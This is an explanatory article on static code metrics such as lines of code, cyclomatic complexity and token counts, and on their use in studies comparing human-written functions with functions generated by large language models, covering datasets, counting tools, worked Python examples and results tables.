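# Static code metrics for comparing human-written and LLM-generated functions: lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, token counts and identifier length

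## What is counted, and how human and AI functions are paired

A static code metric is a number that a tool computes from the text of a program without running it. Examples include the number of lines in a function, the number of places where it can branch, the number of words and symbols it contains, and the number of characters in its name. Software engineers have used such metrics since the 1970s, mostly to find code that may be hard to read, test or change. More recently, researchers have used them as an easy way to compare functions written by people with those written by large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code and can write a whole function from a sentence or two of description.

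Much of the evidence comes from one group at the University of Naples Federico II. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared Python and Java functions from public projects with versions that three models produced from the same descriptions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added C, more metrics and statistical tests. The two studies share their Python and Java data, so any agreement between them on those languages is not a replication.

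### Counting instead of running

Static metrics need only a function's text, so researchers can use them to compare functions that are hard to run. Benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests, let researchers run two functions on the same inputs. Functions from real projects are harder to compare this way because they call other parts of a program that the researcher does not have, they need a particular build system, and most have no tests. Improta and colleagues would have needed tests or some other way to check nearly 800,000 functions in three languages.

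However, the counts cannot show whether a function works. Improta and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the models' published benchmark scores as outside evidence that the models can write working code. They treat their own metrics as proxies, which are quantities measured in place of others that are harder to measure. Five proxies recur throughout this literature.

| Metric | What the tool counts | What researchers take it to indicate |
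|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (NLOC) | Lines of a function that are neither blank nor comment | Size, verbosity |
| Cyclomatic complexity (CC; some tools write CCN) | Linearly independent paths through a function, usually decision points plus one | Logical complexity |
| Token count | Units of code such as keywords, names, literals, operators and punctuation marks | Syntactic richness |
| Unique tokens | Different tokens in all the code by one author, where a model counts as one author | Richness of vocabulary and expression |
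| Function-name length | Characters in the function's name | Descriptiveness |

A decision point is a place where execution can branch, such as an `if`, a loop condition or an exception handler.

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024) had already used the same five metrics in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*. They wanted to build a detector for ChatGPT's code and used the metrics for a first look at how that code differs from human-written code. Cotroneo and colleagues use them to assess code quality, alongside defects and security flaws.

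Anyone who runs the same tool with the same settings gets the same count. What that count indicates is a matter of interpretation, and neither Naples study checks its interpretations against people, for instance by timing programmers as they read. Xu and colleagues define NLOC and, in the same list, call it an insufficient proxy for complexity. According to its published description, *Lizard*, the tool that computes lines and branches in all three studies, calculates how complex code looks rather than how complex it really is.

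Improta and colleagues use fourteen metrics because any single metric is weak. They add nesting depth (how many branches or loops sit inside one another), the number of parameters, a set of measures based on operator and operand counts, and a "maintainability index" that combines several of the other metrics. Together, the metrics give a fuller description of a function than one would, but they all measure only its text.

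### A running example

The two Python functions below, invented for illustration, show the gap between a count and its interpretation. Each takes a setting from a configuration file and returns a port, the number between 1 and 65535 that identifies a network service on a computer. `ConfigError` is an error type defined elsewhere in the program.

Version A:

```python
def parse_port(value, default=8080):
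    if value is None or value == "":
        return default
    try:
        port = int(value)
    except ValueError:
        raise ConfigError("not a number")
    if port not in range(1, 65536):
        raise ConfigError("out of range")
    return port
```

Version B:

```python
def parse_port(value, default=8080):
    return int(value) if value else default
```

The two versions agree on ordinary inputs. Both return the number 443 for the text "443" and 8080 for an empty text. They differ on bad inputs. Given "70000", version A raises a `ConfigError` because no such port exists, while version B returns 70000, which causes a failure only when later code tries to open the port. Given "abc", version A raises a `ConfigError`, which the rest of the program can catch and report as a faulty setting. Version B lets through the `ValueError` that Python's `int` raises, and a program that expects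 only `ConfigError` will crash.

Version A is longer and has more branches, but readers can interpret the same counts differently. A reader who equates length with verbosity will call it wordy, and one who equates branches with logical complexity will call it harder to follow. Someone who has to keep the program running may well prefer it, because the extra lines contain the checks. The counts also don't reliably reflect behaviour. If a programmer moved both checks into a helper function, `parse_port` would shrink to a few lines, but the program would behave exactly as before.

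Version A also shows why researchers cannot simply run such code. If it is taken out of its program and called with "abc", Python raises an error because `ConfigError` is not defined.

Real pairs can also have equal counts but behave differently. Xu and colleagues print two Java functions called `findAdminPort`, one by a developer and one by ChatGPT, which look for a port number under three names in turn. The developer wrote two `if` statements in a row, while ChatGPT wrote a loop with an `if` inside. Excluding the one comment line, each function has ten lines and two decision points. But the developer's function returns the port as text, while ChatGPT's returns it as an integer, or −1 if it finds nothing. Code that calls one would not compile with the other in its place.

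### Where the human functions come from

The Naples design starts from functions that have a docstring, the description programmers attach to a function. The researchers extract each docstring, give it to a model as a prompt, and compare the model's output with the human-written function.

The human-written Python and Java functions come originally from CodeSearchNet, which Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) assembled for research on code search and describe in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*. They took public GitHub repositories that at least one other project uses, left out those whose licence does not permit redistribution, and paired functions with their documentation. They then removed functions of fewer than three lines, functions with "test" in the name, constructors, standard methods such as Python's `__str__`, and near-duplicates. Because the collection predates the widespread use of language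 models to write code, the label "human" is safe. However, the collection represents only some kinds of human code, since it consists of documented functions from published projects that other projects depend on and includes few throwaway scripts or student exercises.

The rule about short functions applied only to the human functions, so the human half of the data has a minimum length that the models' half lacks. Version B above, whose body is a single line, would have been excluded if a person had written it but kept if a model had written it from a docstring.

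Xu and colleagues built HMCorp, a dataset that pairs human-written functions with ChatGPT-generated ones, from CodeSearchNet. They discarded empty functions, automatically generated code, and functions whose docstring contained HTML tags, web addresses, characters outside the basic English set, questions, or notes such as "todo" and "deprecate". They then dropped the 10% of remaining functions with the shortest docstrings, as too uninformative, and the 10% with the longest, as too confusing. This left 336,668 docstrings for Python and 275,467 for Java. In April 2023 they sent each docstring to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and kept the 288,508 Python pairs and 222,335 Java pairs for which it returned a complete function.

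The published version of HMCorp omits docstrings and repository names. Cotroneo and colleagues needed the docstrings to give other models the same requests, so they matched each function back to CodeSearchNet by the similarity of its body and signature (its name and parameters). They dropped 3,259 Python functions and about 540 Java functions for which they found no match. The final samples contain 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions.

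HMCorp has no C, so Improta and colleagues built the C part of their dataset from TheVault, a collection of functions and docstrings in ten languages. Nguyen Manh, Le Hai and colleagues (2023, *The Vault*) extracted this collection from The Stack, a three-terabyte archive of permissively licensed source code, and cleaned it with thirteen rules and a small classifier that scores how well a docstring fits its function. Improta and colleagues took 487,185 C functions from TheVault's "small" and "medium" sets and kept the 280,518 whose docstrings had about 25 tokens or more.

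For the C sample, the Naples group describes the small and medium sets as a division by file size, whereas Nguyen Manh and colleagues describe them as samples of 5% and 20% of their training data. Selection by file size, unlike random sampling, could favour functions of a certain length. The C sample also has a 25-token minimum for docstrings, which is roughly the average docstring length in Python and Java, and its docstrings average 39 tokens. The models therefore received more detailed requests in C, which may partly explain a difference between C and the other languages.

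### The models

Each human function has three generated counterparts. In Python and Java, one is the ChatGPT function that the group inherited from HMCorp. The group generated the other two with two code models, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct (33 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct (32 billion). It ran both in quantized form, which stores the parameters at reduced precision to save memory. These two models received the signature and the docstring, whereas ChatGPT had received only the docstring, a difference that matters most for names.

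For C, Improta and colleagues could no longer access gpt-3.5-turbo under the same conditions as in 2023, so they used gpt-oss-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. To test whether the two models were interchangeable, they had gpt-oss-20B rewrite 1,000 of the Python and 1,000 of the Java functions that ChatGPT had already written. They concluded that the models were not interchangeable. Their tables still list both as "OpenAI GPT", so that row refers to ChatGPT for Python and Java but to gpt-oss-20B for C.

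| Language | Source of the human functions | Functions | Repositories | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | CodeSearchNet, through HMCorp | 285,249 | 12,632 | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
| Java | CodeSearchNet, through HMCorp | 221,795 | 4,296 | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
| C | TheVault | 280,518 | 17,139 | gpt-oss-20B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |

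After generation, the group made the indentation consistent, removed the explanations and usage examples that models often add, and ran light checks for fragments that did not parse. Some functions came back empty or cut short, and their effect on the averages depends on how they are handled.

These generators date from 2023 to 2025 and are well behind the models that programmers use at the end of 2026, so findings about them may not apply to newer models.

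### What the pairing holds constant

A paired comparison matches each human function with a model's function written from the same description. Improta and colleagues argue that any difference is then attributable to authorship, since the task is the same. Pairing rules out one other explanation, that the people had larger tasks, which could be the case if researchers collected human and AI code from different places.

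However, the pairing does not give the two authors the same information. The developer knew the whole project, including which errors the program catches, what the callers pass in, and which mistakes users had made before. The model got a couple of dozen words and, usually, a signature. If the docstring of `parse_port` is "Return the port in value, or default if value is empty," version B does everything it describes. The upper limit on ports is common knowledge among programmers, but the model could not have learned from the request that the program has a `ConfigError`. A difference between the two versions may come from the model's habits or from missing information, and the pairing cannot separate the two.

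The docstrings are also imperfect as requests, because they were not written for that purpose. Husain and colleagues note that some are out of date, and that they cannot tell how accurately each one describes its function. Nguyen Manh and colleagues found a Python function in CodeSearchNet, `has_urls`, whose entire description is "Handy for templates." The length limits in HMCorp exclude a docstring that short, but not one of normal length that describes an earlier version of the function.

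The human functions were public on GitHub, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Improta and colleagues point out that a model that had memorized the original would write something closer to it, which would make the measured differences too small rather than too large. They seem right about the direction of this effect, but they had no way to estimate its size.

### Tools and tests

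Three tools produce the counts. Lizard, an open-source analyser that supports more than twenty languages, finds the functions in a piece of code and computes NLOC and cyclomatic complexity for each. Tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser for its own models, uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a fixed vocabulary from character sequences that often occur together. It splits text into subword tokens, so a long name may become several tokens. Pygments, a library used mostly for syntax highlighting, splits code into lexical tokens, the units of the language's grammar, so a name such as `ConfigError` is one token regardless of its length.

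Cotroneo and colleagues used lizard and tiktoken, as Xu and colleagues had. Improta and colleagues also used lizard but counted operators and operands with Pygments. The average token counts of 2025 and the operator and operand counts of 2026 are therefore based on different kinds of tokens.

The 2025 paper reports an average of each metric for each author. The 2026 paper also tests the pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each pair, the test subtracts one author's count from the other's. It then ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The two sums would be about equal if neither author tended to write more than the other. The group ran many of these tests, so it applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

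With more than 200,000 pairs in each language, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant in a test of this kind, so the size of the difference is more informative. Improta and colleagues measure it by the median difference within pairs, with a 95% interval that they calculate from 1,000 random resamples of the pairs. Neither the test nor the median difference applies to the number of unique tokens, because it is a single figure for everything an author wrote in a language and so there are no pairs to compare.

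## Lines of code

Tools differ in what they count as a line, although the number of lines looks like the simplest of the five metrics. Battaglin (2024), in *Software Code Metric Libraries and their Differences*, traces the idea to when programmers measured a program by the punch cards it filled. Programmers have since developed several line counts, each with different rules about what to leave out.

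Physical lines are all the lines from the start of a function to its end, including blank lines and comments. SciTools' *Lines*, a manual page for a code analyser, defines the count as the last line number minus the first, plus one. Source lines leave out blank lines and comments. Some definitions, including Battaglin's, also leave out any line that contains only a brace or parenthesis. Logical lines are statements, regardless of line breaks, so a statement spread over three lines counts as one logical line, and two statements on the same line count as two.

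NLOC is a count of source lines. Cotroneo and colleagues define it as excluding only comments, while Improta and colleagues also exclude blank lines. Both papers measured it with lizard, so the difference in wording did not affect the counts.

The same name can refer to different line counts. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation of an open-source tool for Python, defines "LOC" as the count of every line. Analizo (2024), another analyser, uses "LOC" to count only lines that are neither blank nor comments.

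### How lizard and Radon count

Lizard's documentation describes its count only as "lines of code without comments", but its source code shows that it counts each line of a function that contains something other than a comment. A blank line therefore adds nothing, a brace on its own line adds one, and a statement spread over three lines adds three. In Python, Lizard subtracts docstrings in triple quotes. It also starts each function at `def`, which leaves out decorators, lines such as `@property` that sit above a function and change how it behaves.

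Radon counts lines per file, not per function. It sorts every line into one of four groups, which should add up to the total: source lines, multi-line strings, comment-only lines, and blank lines. A decorator or a closing bracket on its own line fits none of the other groups, so it counts as a source line. Multi-line docstrings count as multi-line strings. One-line docstrings count as comments, according to Tessl's *Raw Code Metrics*, a third-party guide.

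| Line in a Python, Java or C function | Does it add to lizard's NLOC? | Does it add to Radon's source lines (Python only)? |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line | No | No |
| Line with only a comment | No | No |
| Docstring (Python) | No, if in triple quotes | No |
| Brace or bracket on its own line | Yes | Yes |
| Decorator (Python) | No, it is outside the function | Yes |
| Statement spread over three lines | Three lines | Three source lines, one logical line |

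Radon's documentation is not fully consistent. In one sample report, the four groups add up correctly to 63 lines. But an example in Radon's programming guide gives 12 source lines for a 12-line function that includes a four-line docstring, when the count should be 8 by Radon's own equation.

Tools differ in which lines they count as code. According to pygount's *Background*, pygount ignores lines that contain only brackets or punctuation, as well as Python's `pass`, a statement that does nothing. As a result, it reports about 5 to 15 percent fewer lines for C-like languages than similar tools. Cloc has a setting for whether docstrings count as code. Battaglin ran 13 tools on the same files and found that their results sometimes differed considerably, so line counts from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies used the same tool and settings.

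The docstring rule does not affect the Naples results, because the researchers removed the docstrings. The rule could matter a lot in a study that kept them, since a docstring can easily be longer than the code it describes.

### Changing the count without changing the function

Version A of `parse_port` has an NLOC of 10, and version B has an NLOC of 2. A programmer could also write version B with an `if` statement and two returns:

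```python
def parse_port(value, default=8080):
    if value:
        return int(value)
    return default
```

This function behaves exactly like version B, but its NLOC is 4. The number of lexical tokens rises only from 19 to 20, and there is still one decision point. Another way to reach 4 is to leave every token of version B as it is and break up the signature:

```python
def parse_port(
        value,
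        default=8080):
    return int(value) if value else default
```

| Form of version B | NLOC | Logical lines | Lexical tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| Signature over three lines | 4 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| `if` with two returns | 4 | 4 | 20 | 1 |

A formatter lays out code according to fixed rules. Black, a common one for Python, would put the broken signature back on one line, and NLOC would return to 2. Researchers should therefore pass all the code through one formatter before they compare lines, or part of the difference they find may come from where each author breaks lines. But neither formatting nor counting logical lines would remove the difference between the `if` version and the original, because the two contain different statements.

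Layout matters even more in languages with braces. Battaglin reproduces an example Jerry Fitzpatrick published in 1997, in which the same C search function takes 5 lines in one layout and 15 in another. The longer version puts each parameter and each brace on its own line and contains one redundant declaration. Excluding comments does not shorten it, because all its comments share a line with code. Excluding lines that contain only a brace reduces the counts to 4 and 9.

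Line counts need an explicit rule for comments because models differ widely in how much they comment. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, used Radon to measure 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. On problems of medium difficulty, programs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.88 physical lines, nearly twice the 29.44 for DeepSeek-R1, but slightly fewer source lines (24.28 against 24.99). Gemini's programs averaged 16.62 comment lines, while DeepSeek's had almost none, and Gemini also left more blank lines. Source lines are better for comparing the amount of code, but a measure of how much text a reviewer must read would include comments.

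### Human functions are about twice as long

Improta and colleagues found that human functions had more lines, on average, than those of every model in all three languages.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.76 | 14.09 | 26.41 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT; gpt-oss-20B for C) | 6.80 | 8.95 | 14.51 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.66 | 7.61 | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.23 | 6.84 | 12.51 |
| Average of the three models | 6.56 | 7.80 | 11.36 |
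| Human mean divided by model average | 1.95 | 1.81 | 2.32 |

The 2025 paper reported an average gap of 6.75 lines for Python and Java combined. The means in the 2026 paper give a gap of about 6.2 lines, and the figures for Qwen differ between the two papers.

Layout probably does not explain much of the gap. The group does not mention a formatter, so line breaks presumably stayed where each author had put them. But the gap is just as large in Halstead volume, which ignores line breaks and combines the number of operators and operands in a function with the number of different ones. Volume is 2.23 times as high for human code in Python, 2.03 times in Java and 2.57 times in C. These ratios are slightly higher than those for lines, partly because volume also rises with vocabulary. The rule about braces could not close the gap either. Even if it removed 15 percent of the human lines in C and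 none of the models', human functions would still average more than 22 lines.

Function length also varies a lot between models. In C, gpt-oss-20B's functions are about twice as long as DeepSeek's, and the human functions are 1.8 times as long as gpt-oss-20B's. Improta and colleagues describe DeepSeek as the most compressed model in every language, but Qwen's Java functions have fewer lines. In their test on Python and Java functions, gpt-oss-20B wrote longer code than ChatGPT, so the gap between the human and OpenAI-model functions in C might have been wider with ChatGPT.

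Some of the gap comes from how the researchers built the dataset. The three-line minimum for human functions in Python and Java raises the human averages. The researchers also capped the output of the models they ran at 512 tokens, so these models could not match the longest human functions. DeepSeek returned nothing for 19,612 Python docstrings and 19,071 Java ones. If the averages count these as functions of zero lines, removing them would raise DeepSeek's mean from 5.66 to about 6.1 in Python and from 7.61 to about 8.3 in Java, still far below the human means.

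### Concise or incomplete?

Cotroneo and colleagues described AI-generated code as tending to be more concise, which suggests that it does the same work in fewer lines. A year later, Improta and colleagues, from the same group, argued that the models' functions are shorter "likely because they implement narrower behavior". In their view, the extra lines in human-written functions contain things the models leave out, such as error handling, edge cases, configuration and parameter checks.

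Concise and incomplete code both give maintainers less to read, but incomplete code also leaves them to add the missing lines later, perhaps after something has failed.

Both explanations apply to the running example, where version A is eight lines longer than version B. Rewriting version B with an `if` statement would add two lines without changing its behaviour. The other six lines contain checks that version B lacks. So a quarter of the difference is style and the rest is missing behaviour, though the proportions in real code could be quite different.

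Neither Naples study divides the measured gap in this way. Improta and colleagues did not count how many functions check their inputs or catch errors, so their explanation is an inference from the general pattern. The best test would compare only functions that work. Huang and colleagues do this for models by separately analysing the programs that pass LiveCodeBench's tests, since an incorrect program may be short only because it lacks an operation or a branch. The Naples functions have no tests, and even if they did, the result would depend on what the tests covered, since version B would pass any test that used only valid ports.

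Some indirect evidence suggests that the models' functions are incomplete. Pylint, a tool that looks for likely mistakes in Python code, warns when a function never uses one of its parameters. Cotroneo and colleagues report 111,703 of these warnings for DeepSeek and 213,264 for Qwen, each from 285,249 requests, although one function can trigger several. Both models had received the signature of the human-written function, so an unused parameter may be an option or a piece of data that the original handled and the model's version does not. ChatGPT, which had not received the signature and could choose its own parameters, triggered only 32,992. Some of the unused parameters may be `self`, the object that a Python method belongs to, which is hard to use without knowing what the object contains. Those functions would still be incomplete, but because of missing information rather than model error.

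The warnings about human code also suggest that people wrote more error handling. The most common included 10,108 about Python functions that catch one error and raise another without recording the original, and 9,749 about Java methods that catch too broad a class of errors. Both warnings can arise only in functions that handle errors, and neither is among the most frequent warnings that the paper lists for the models.

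There is less evidence that people used more lines to do the same thing. Pylint found 22,619 unnecessary `else` lines after a `return` in the human Python code. Removing each of these `else` lines would shorten the average function by about 0.08 lines, while the gap in Python is 6.2 lines. This habit therefore explains little of the gap, but people may well be wordy in other ways that Pylint does not check.

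The results for C also fit the idea that the models leave things out. C has no exceptions, so a careful programmer checks the result of each call that might fail, which adds lines. The average human function grows from 14.09 lines in Java to 26.41 in C, while DeepSeek's shrinks from 7.61 to 7.05. If DeepSeek were only more concise, its functions should also have grown. A lack of detail in the requests is probably not the reason, because the C docstrings were the longest of the three. However, the comparison is loose because the C functions come from a different collection and do different jobs.

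Whether a model "left out" a check also depends on what the docstring asked for. A developer given only the same docstring might have written an equally short function, but the Naples studies have no such comparison group.

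## Cyclomatic complexity

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) depends only on where a function can branch, so unlike a line count, it does not change when a programmer lays out the same code differently. Splitting version B's signature over three lines doubled its NLOC but left its CC the same.

Thomas McCabe, then at the US National Security Agency, proposed cyclomatic complexity as an alternative to limits on module length. At the time, IBM capped its modules at 50 lines to keep them manageable, and the contractor TRW capped them at two pages. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `IF THEN` statements could have as many as 33.5 million paths from start to finish, and that programmers would probably test only a small percentage of them.

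### The control-flow graph

A control-flow graph shows the orders in which the parts of a function can run. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. McCabe's formula needs only the size of the graph:

V(G) = E − N + 2P

V(G) is the cyclomatic complexity of the graph G, E is the number of edges, and N is the number of nodes. P is the number of connected components, which are pieces of the graph with no edges between them. A single function's graph has one component, so P is 1 and the formula becomes E − N + 2.

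For example, the form of version B with an `if` and two returns has a graph with four nodes: the test of `value`, `return int(value)`, `return default`, and an exit. Two edges leave the test, one for each outcome, and one edge runs from each return to the exit. With four edges and four nodes, V(G) = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2.

The formula comes from graph theory. In a graph where every node can reach every other, E − N + P is the number of independent circuits, or closed loops. A function's graph has no path from its exit back to its entry, so McCabe imagined an extra edge connecting them. This adds one edge per component, which makes the formula E − N + 2P.

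For a function with one entry and one exit, cyclomatic complexity equals the number of decision points plus one. In a function with no branches, every node except the exit has exactly one edge leaving it, so there are N − 1 edges. Each two-way decision adds one more edge. With D decisions, E = N − 1 + D, and substituting this into E − N + 2 gives D + 1. A tool can therefore count decisions in the source code without building the graph. A `switch` with 20 possible outcomes has 20 edges leaving it instead of one, so it counts as 19 decisions.

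### Independent paths and the limit of ten

McCabe's CC counts the linearly independent paths through a function, rather than all of its paths. A function with a loop may have infinitely many paths, since it can go round the loop any number of times. If each path is described by how often it uses each edge, the numbers for going round the loop twice are double those for going round once, minus those for not going round at all. Two paths are therefore enough to generate all the others, so a function with one loop and no other branch has a CC of 2. McCabe's 25 `IF THEN` statements have 33.5 million paths but a CC of 26.

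McCabe defined a basis as a set of independent paths that generates all the others, and he wanted programmers to test every path in it. Version A's basis has five paths if the two halves of its `or` count as separate decisions. The inputs `None`, an empty string, "abc", "70000" and "443" cover all five.

Testing a basis set of paths is stricter than running every branch at least once. Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the example of a faulty function called `count`. Three tests ran every branch without revealing the fault. Two more tests completed the basis set, and both produced a wrong answer.

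McCabe also proposed an upper limit of 10. Programmers on projects that used the metric had to calculate CC as they wrote, and to split up or redo any module that scored higher. McCabe called the limit "reasonable, but not magical" and made an exception for large case statements, in which a program picks one of many independent options. People often cite the limit without these qualifications. For example, the README of the Python package `mccabe`, hosted by Google's Fuchsia operating-system project, describes anything above 10 as too complex.

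### Where tools disagree

The rule "decision points plus one" does not specify what counts as a decision. The most common dispute is whether to count `and` and `or`. McCabe counted `IF C1 AND C2` as two decisions because a programmer could write it as two nested `IF` statements.

Some tools count C's `&&` ("and") operator as a branch when computing cyclomatic complexity (CC), and others ignore it. A prospective customer told GrammaTech that its analyser, CodeSonar, had given a C function a CC of 3 when it should have been 2. The customer's older tool, QA/C, had ignored the `&&`. GrammaTech replied that `&&` is a branch because C evaluates its second half only if the first half is true. A tool that ignores it may lead a team to write too few tests.

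Qt's *what is cyclomatic complexity* gives the opposite rule, in which the contents of a Boolean expression do not affect CC. Qt compares this to decision coverage, a testing standard that requires only that each whole condition be both true and false at some point during testing. GrammaTech was criticising a competitor, but its rule is the one in McCabe's paper. SciTools avoids the choice by reporting plain, strict and modified CC as separate metrics.

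Three tools that researchers might use on Python code differ in much more than how they treat `and` and `or`. Lizard and Radon count decisions directly, while the `mccabe` package (Batchelder, *mccabe.py*) builds a graph and applies McCabe's formula to it. The table shows how much each construct adds to the complexity score. A dash means the tool's documentation does not list that construct.

| Construct | Lizard | Radon | `mccabe` |
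|---|---|---|---|
| `and`, `or` (`&&`, `\|\|`) | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Conditional expression, such as `a if x else b` | 1 | – | 0 |
| `switch` or `match` | 1 per case | – | 0 |
| Exception handlers | – | 1 per `except` | 1 per `except`, plus 1 for the `try` |
| Comprehension, a loop inside an expression | – | 1 | 0 |
| Function inside a function | Separate score in Python | – | 1, plus its own decisions |
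| Default parameter | 1 in JavaScript and TypeScript | – | 0 |

The zeros for `mccabe` arise because its graph treats a simple statement as one node, whatever it contains. It also treats a whole `match` statement, Python's version of `switch`, as one node, so it misses any `if` statements inside. A `try` with one `except` adds 2 because the graph contains three routes: through the `try` block, through the handler, and past both.

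Tools also differ in how they count some constructs. Radon adds 1 for a comprehension because it is equivalent to a `for` loop, whereas The Coatless Professor's *CQ012*, a check for Python packages, adds 1 only for an `if` clause inside the comprehension. Radon also adds 1 for `assert` and for `with`, a statement that opens a resource and closes it afterwards, but the `mccabe` package adds nothing for either.

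McCabe counted the cases in a `switch`, using N − 1 for N cases. Lizard's *Theory* nevertheless describes counting cases as a departure from McCabe and offers an option, `-Emccabe`, for a strict count. According to Qt's *Metric-McCabeComplexity*, the Axivion analyser counts only the cases that contain code, so labels that share one block of code count once.

The `CyclomaticComplexity` rule in PMD, a Java analyser, flags methods with excessive branching. Improta and colleagues use PMD to look for defects and classify this warning as an "Algorithm" defect, alongside mistakes such as faulty loop conditions. High CC therefore counts as a defect in their Java data, so CC and defects are bound to be somewhat correlated.

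The version of a tool can matter as much as the choice of tool. Lizard had 14 releases between September 2025 and August 2026. By version 1.24.3, in October 2026, it added 1 to a function's CC for each default parameter in JavaScript and TypeScript, because the default is evaluated only when the caller supplies no value. According to the documentation, existing scores can rise as a result. In JavaScript, version B of `parse_port` would have a CC of 3 rather than 2, because of `default=8080`. The Naples data contain no JavaScript, but anyone comparing languages with a recent version of Lizard should check whether this rule affects their scores.

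### When a counting rule looks like a difference between authors

Version A of `parse_port` has two `if` statements, an `or` and an `except`, so its CC is 5, or 4 if the tool ignores `or`. Version B's only decision point is a conditional expression, so its CC is 2 if the tool counts conditional expressions and 1 if it doesn't.

| Counting rule | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
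| Count `or` and conditional expressions | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Count conditional expressions but not `or`, as Axivion's list does | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| `mccabe` package | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The `mccabe` package also gives version A a complexity of 5, but it ignores the `or` and adds 2 for the `try`. The difference between the versions is twice as large under its rules as under Axivion's.

The effect of a tool's counting rules is easy to see when comparing two functions, but in a large dataset it could be mistaken for a difference between authors. Suppose that people and a model both average three decisions per function, but the model writes a third of its decisions as conditional expressions where people use `if` statements. A tool that counts both forms gives each author an average CC of 4. The `mccabe` package, which doesn't count conditional expressions, gives people 4 and the model 3, so the model's code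 would appear simpler when only its style is different. A larger sample would not help, because the same difference in style would appear throughout it.

Error handling could have a similar effect. The warnings about exceptions in the Naples data suggest that people write more `try` statements than models do. If so, the `mccabe` package would exaggerate the difference by counting each one twice.

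Both Naples studies used lizard to measure every author's code. Since lizard counts conditional expressions and Boolean operators, a preference for either probably had little effect on the results. C macros are a more likely problem. A macro is a named piece of code that the compiler pastes in wherever the name appears, and it may contain branches. Lizard does not expand macros, so it misses those branches. People probably use project macros more often than models do, because the models cannot see the project. If so, the true difference in C is larger than the measured one.

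Even when counted correctly, CC reflects both style and behaviour. Version A's CC is three higher than version B's. One point comes from the `or`, which is a difference in style because `if value` in version B already covers both `None` and an empty string. The other two come from checks that version B lacks.

### Nested branches and hidden branches

CC gives every decision the same weight, however deeply it is nested. A `switch` with 20 cases has a CC of 20 or 21, depending on whether the tool counts the last case, while three nested loops have a CC of 4. Most programmers would find the `switch` easier, because they can read one case at a time and forget it before the next, whereas in the innermost loop they have to keep track of all three loops. McCabe's exception for large case statements addresses their high scores, but the paper has no penalty for nesting.

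Nesting depth is a separate metric for this purpose. It is the number of control structures around the most deeply nested code in a function, so it is 3 for the loops and 1 for the `switch`. Lizard's documentation gives the example of an `if` inside two nested `for` loops inside a `while` loop. This code has a CC of 5, well below McCabe's limit, but its depth of 4 is above lizard's default limit of 3, which comes from the Linux kernel's coding style. However, nesting depth reflects only the deepest point, so a function with one deeply nested block gets the same score as a function with ten blocks at the same depth.

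Cognitive complexity combines the two ideas by adding more for a branch the more deeply it is nested. In Debian's *test_cognitive_complexity.py*, the tests for a Python package that computes the metric, three control structures nested inside one another add 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. Three loops in a row would add 1 each, for a total of 3, although both arrangements have a CC of 4. The package also adds 1 when a function calls itself, and it starts from 0 rather than 1. According to Debian's *ast.py*, part of the package's source, a function defined inside another also deepens the nesting. By these rules version A scores 4 and version B scores 1. Improta and colleagues measured nesting depth but not cognitive complexity.

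None of these metrics includes branches in other functions. A programmer could split version A by moving the conversion and its two checks into a helper function:

```python
def parse_port(value, default=8080):
    if value is None or value == "":
        return default
    return to_port(value)
```

`parse_port` and `to_port` now each have a CC of 3. McCabe's formula, with P equal to 2, gives a total of 6 for the pair, one more than the single function in version A. But the average per function has fallen from 5 to 3, and a study that measures only `parse_port` would record a large drop in complexity.

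Library calls hide branches too. `max(ports)` adds nothing to CC, while a loop that compares the ports one at a time adds 2. `int(value)` also adds nothing, although the code behind it checks each character.

This matters for the Naples comparison because a developer can call helpers from elsewhere in the project, while the model has no information about them. The model has to write the logic itself, leave it out, or call a made-up helper. Writing the logic would raise its function's CC relative to the human function's. Leaving it out or calling a made-up helper would add nothing, just as the developer's call to a real helper adds nothing. Neither Naples study counted how often each of these happened.

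### Human functions have about twice as many decisions

Improta and colleagues found that human functions had a higher average CC than every model's functions in all three languages. The human functions also had deeper nesting (shown in brackets in the table).

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.02 (1.25) | 3.68 (1.08) | 5.97 (1.13) |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT; gpt-oss-20B for C) | 2.52 (0.90) | 2.51 (0.87) | 4.68 (0.93) |
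| DeepSeek-Coder | 2.18 (0.77) | 2.06 (0.74) | 1.99 (0.61) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.71 (0.91) | 2.10 (0.65) | 3.21 (1.02) |
| Average of the three models | 2.47 (0.86) | 2.22 (0.75) | 3.29 (0.85) |

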